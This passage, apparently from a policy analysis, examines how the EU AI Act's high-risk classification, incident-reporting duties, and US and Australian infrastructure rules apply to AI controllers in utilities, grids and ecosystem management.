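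Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that this undermines the rules for critical infrastructure, which assume that operators can identify their systems, observe risky activity and reconstruct it after an incident. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft a pump procedure and kept no record, investigators might find the mistake in the procedure but never learn that other utilities had copied it. The paper comes from the same research organisation as the August review and shares most of its authors, so neither independently supports the other.

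Banning the tools may not help much, because several interviewees expected bans to push staff onto personal devices, where the company could not see what they used. Most organisations instead monitored use, trained staff and offered an approved alternative, which reduced unapproved use without ending it. A register would therefore need regular checks of what is running, and contracts that oblige suppliers to announce new AI features.

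### Does an optimiser count as a safety component?

The EU AI Act's main preventive duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water. Their providers must manage risks, test and document the systems, and design them so that people can oversee them.

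The duties for this category now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems already in use by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties.

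Whether a controller that optimises a plant is covered depends on what "safety component" means. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take a narrow view. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems which only improve performance, efficiency or cost fall outside. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

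| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic but does not change the signals |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand or imbalances |
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a data centre | Predicts the load on a network |

On this reading, an AI that schedules a reservoir's turbines to earn more money would probably not count, but one meant to prevent floods by moving the gates probably would, if the dam is part of the water or electricity supply. A controller that does both is harder to classify. Its owner could argue that a separate safety layer provides the protection, much as the draft excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because independent safety systems remain in place. That gives companies a useful incentive to keep safety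 functions out of the AI. The AI at Yokkaichi would fall outside this category in any case, because chemical plants are not on the list.

Some of the exclusions are hard to defend. The draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because its link to harm is indirect, while accepting that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability. It also excludes a system that warns of coming outages, partly because a false warning does not cause one. That reasoning overlooks missed warnings, such as those in Ohio in 2003, when operators ran into trouble because their alarms did not sound.

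The Act can be stricter about AI in a household appliance than about AI that helps to balance a national grid. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, gives the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although its purpose is to save fuel, the AI counts as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

The organisation using the AI must also be a "critical entity", a status governments give to particular operators under a separate directive. A hundred small utilities could use the same model and all fall outside the category because none is important enough by itself.

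The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines. Even for systems that are clearly high-risk, the Act's duties apply to each AI system separately. Providers must register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities, but the Act does not require them to test those systems together.

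### Fisheries, forests and environmental harm

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses almost entirely omits ecosystem management. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* sets out the eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An AI that set fishing quotas or chose which reefs to protect would not fall under any of them. A robot that killed starfish might have to meet product safety rules, but those mainly protect people.

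The rules on incident reporting do cover environmental harm. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment, as well as death, serious injury and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report such incidents. If the flood at the hypothetical reservoir buried a wetland in silt, the controller's provider would have to report it only if the law classified the controller as high-risk, however bad the damage. This rule would not require a report about an AI that ruined a fishery.

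Reporting deadlines are also poorly suited to slow harm. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, or two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. A quota that is slightly too high produces no event for them to notice. The requirement that disruption to infrastructure be "irreversible" could also exclude many incidents. Power returned to Spain and Portugal after about 17 hours, so a similar blackout caused by AI might qualify only because of the resulting deaths or damage.

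Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. This duty could cover incidents involving an agent built on such a model, but not those involving a small learned controller trained for one plant.

### The United States and Australia

The United States has no comparable AI law for infrastructure, so most binding rules are specific to individual sectors. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST has also been working on a profile that would adapt the framework to the needs of critical infrastructure operators. The profile could help utilities ask suppliers for the same evidence, but it would not oblige anyone to produce it.

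NERC's standards bind grid companies under a law that Congress passed two years after the 2003 blackout. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The standards apply whatever software a company uses. They require certified operators for important grid operations, and records of software changes on important computer systems. It is less clear how well these records would capture changes in the behaviour of a controller that retrains itself every night, because the program itself stays the same.

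NERC's standards cover the high-voltage network and large power stations, but generally not local distribution or equipment in people's homes. If the software in a million home batteries learned to charge them in the same cheap hour, it could disturb the grid without any owner or manufacturer breaking a NERC rule.

Nuclear rules are stricter. Under long-standing US regulations, only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and a plant needs approval for a change that could cause a type of malfunction nobody has evaluated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 plan for AI distinguishes levels of autonomy, from software that gives people insight to machines that decide without them. The regulations would make it very difficult to use a learned controller in a safety system. However, a presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations, so this protection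 may change.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act regulates operators rather than the AI they use. According to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, it covers 11 sectors and applies whatever technology is used. Operators must register their assets, report cyber incidents and run a programme to manage risks from computer systems, suppliers, staff and physical hazards.

This avoids the European argument about safety components, because a water company has to manage a serious risk whether the AI protects the pipes or saves electricity. But the reporting duty concerns cyber incidents, which involve unauthorised access or interference, so it would not obviously cover a controller that emptied a reservoir through a faulty decision of its own. The Act also depends more than the EU's on companies knowing what systems they run, because it puts no separate duties on the AI's developer.

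### Are sector rules enough?

Many companies would say that existing sector rules are enough. Grid and nuclear regulators understand the equipment, and they can punish an operator that endangers the public whether or not AI was involved. The large cascading failures so far came from conventional settings and human decisions, which those regulators deal with. A second layer of AI rules also costs money. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules.

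More rules can also make responsibility less clear. Thapa and colleagues find that operators already have to reconcile separate frameworks for cybersecurity, safety, privacy and purchasing, which use different terms and require different evidence. It can then be unclear who approves a model update or who tells the supplier about a fault.

This case is convincing for a single plant with a strong regulator. A nuclear plant probably gains little safety from also having to classify its AI under a general law. The case is much weaker when a problem crosses sectors. An electricity regulator can examine every grid company and still not know that the water companies depend on the same model. The AI Act only partly fills such gaps. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Act doesn't extend sector laws to products they don't already cover.

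Schön and colleagues would go much further. They want developers to complete standard assessments of systemic risk before releasing a model or deploying it at scale, with independent verification instead of self-reporting. That could make sense for a model that thousands of organisations will use, but for a controller on two valves, the assessment might cost more than the controller saves in steam.

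A more modest approach is to amend the rules in each sector and link them. Regulators could add AI models to the registers that operators already keep, make overrides reportable, and combine these records across sectors to identify shared suppliers. The EU's financial supervisors already do something similar for technology companies. Fisheries and forests would need more, because many of the agencies that manage them have no equivalent of a grid regulator to check their software.
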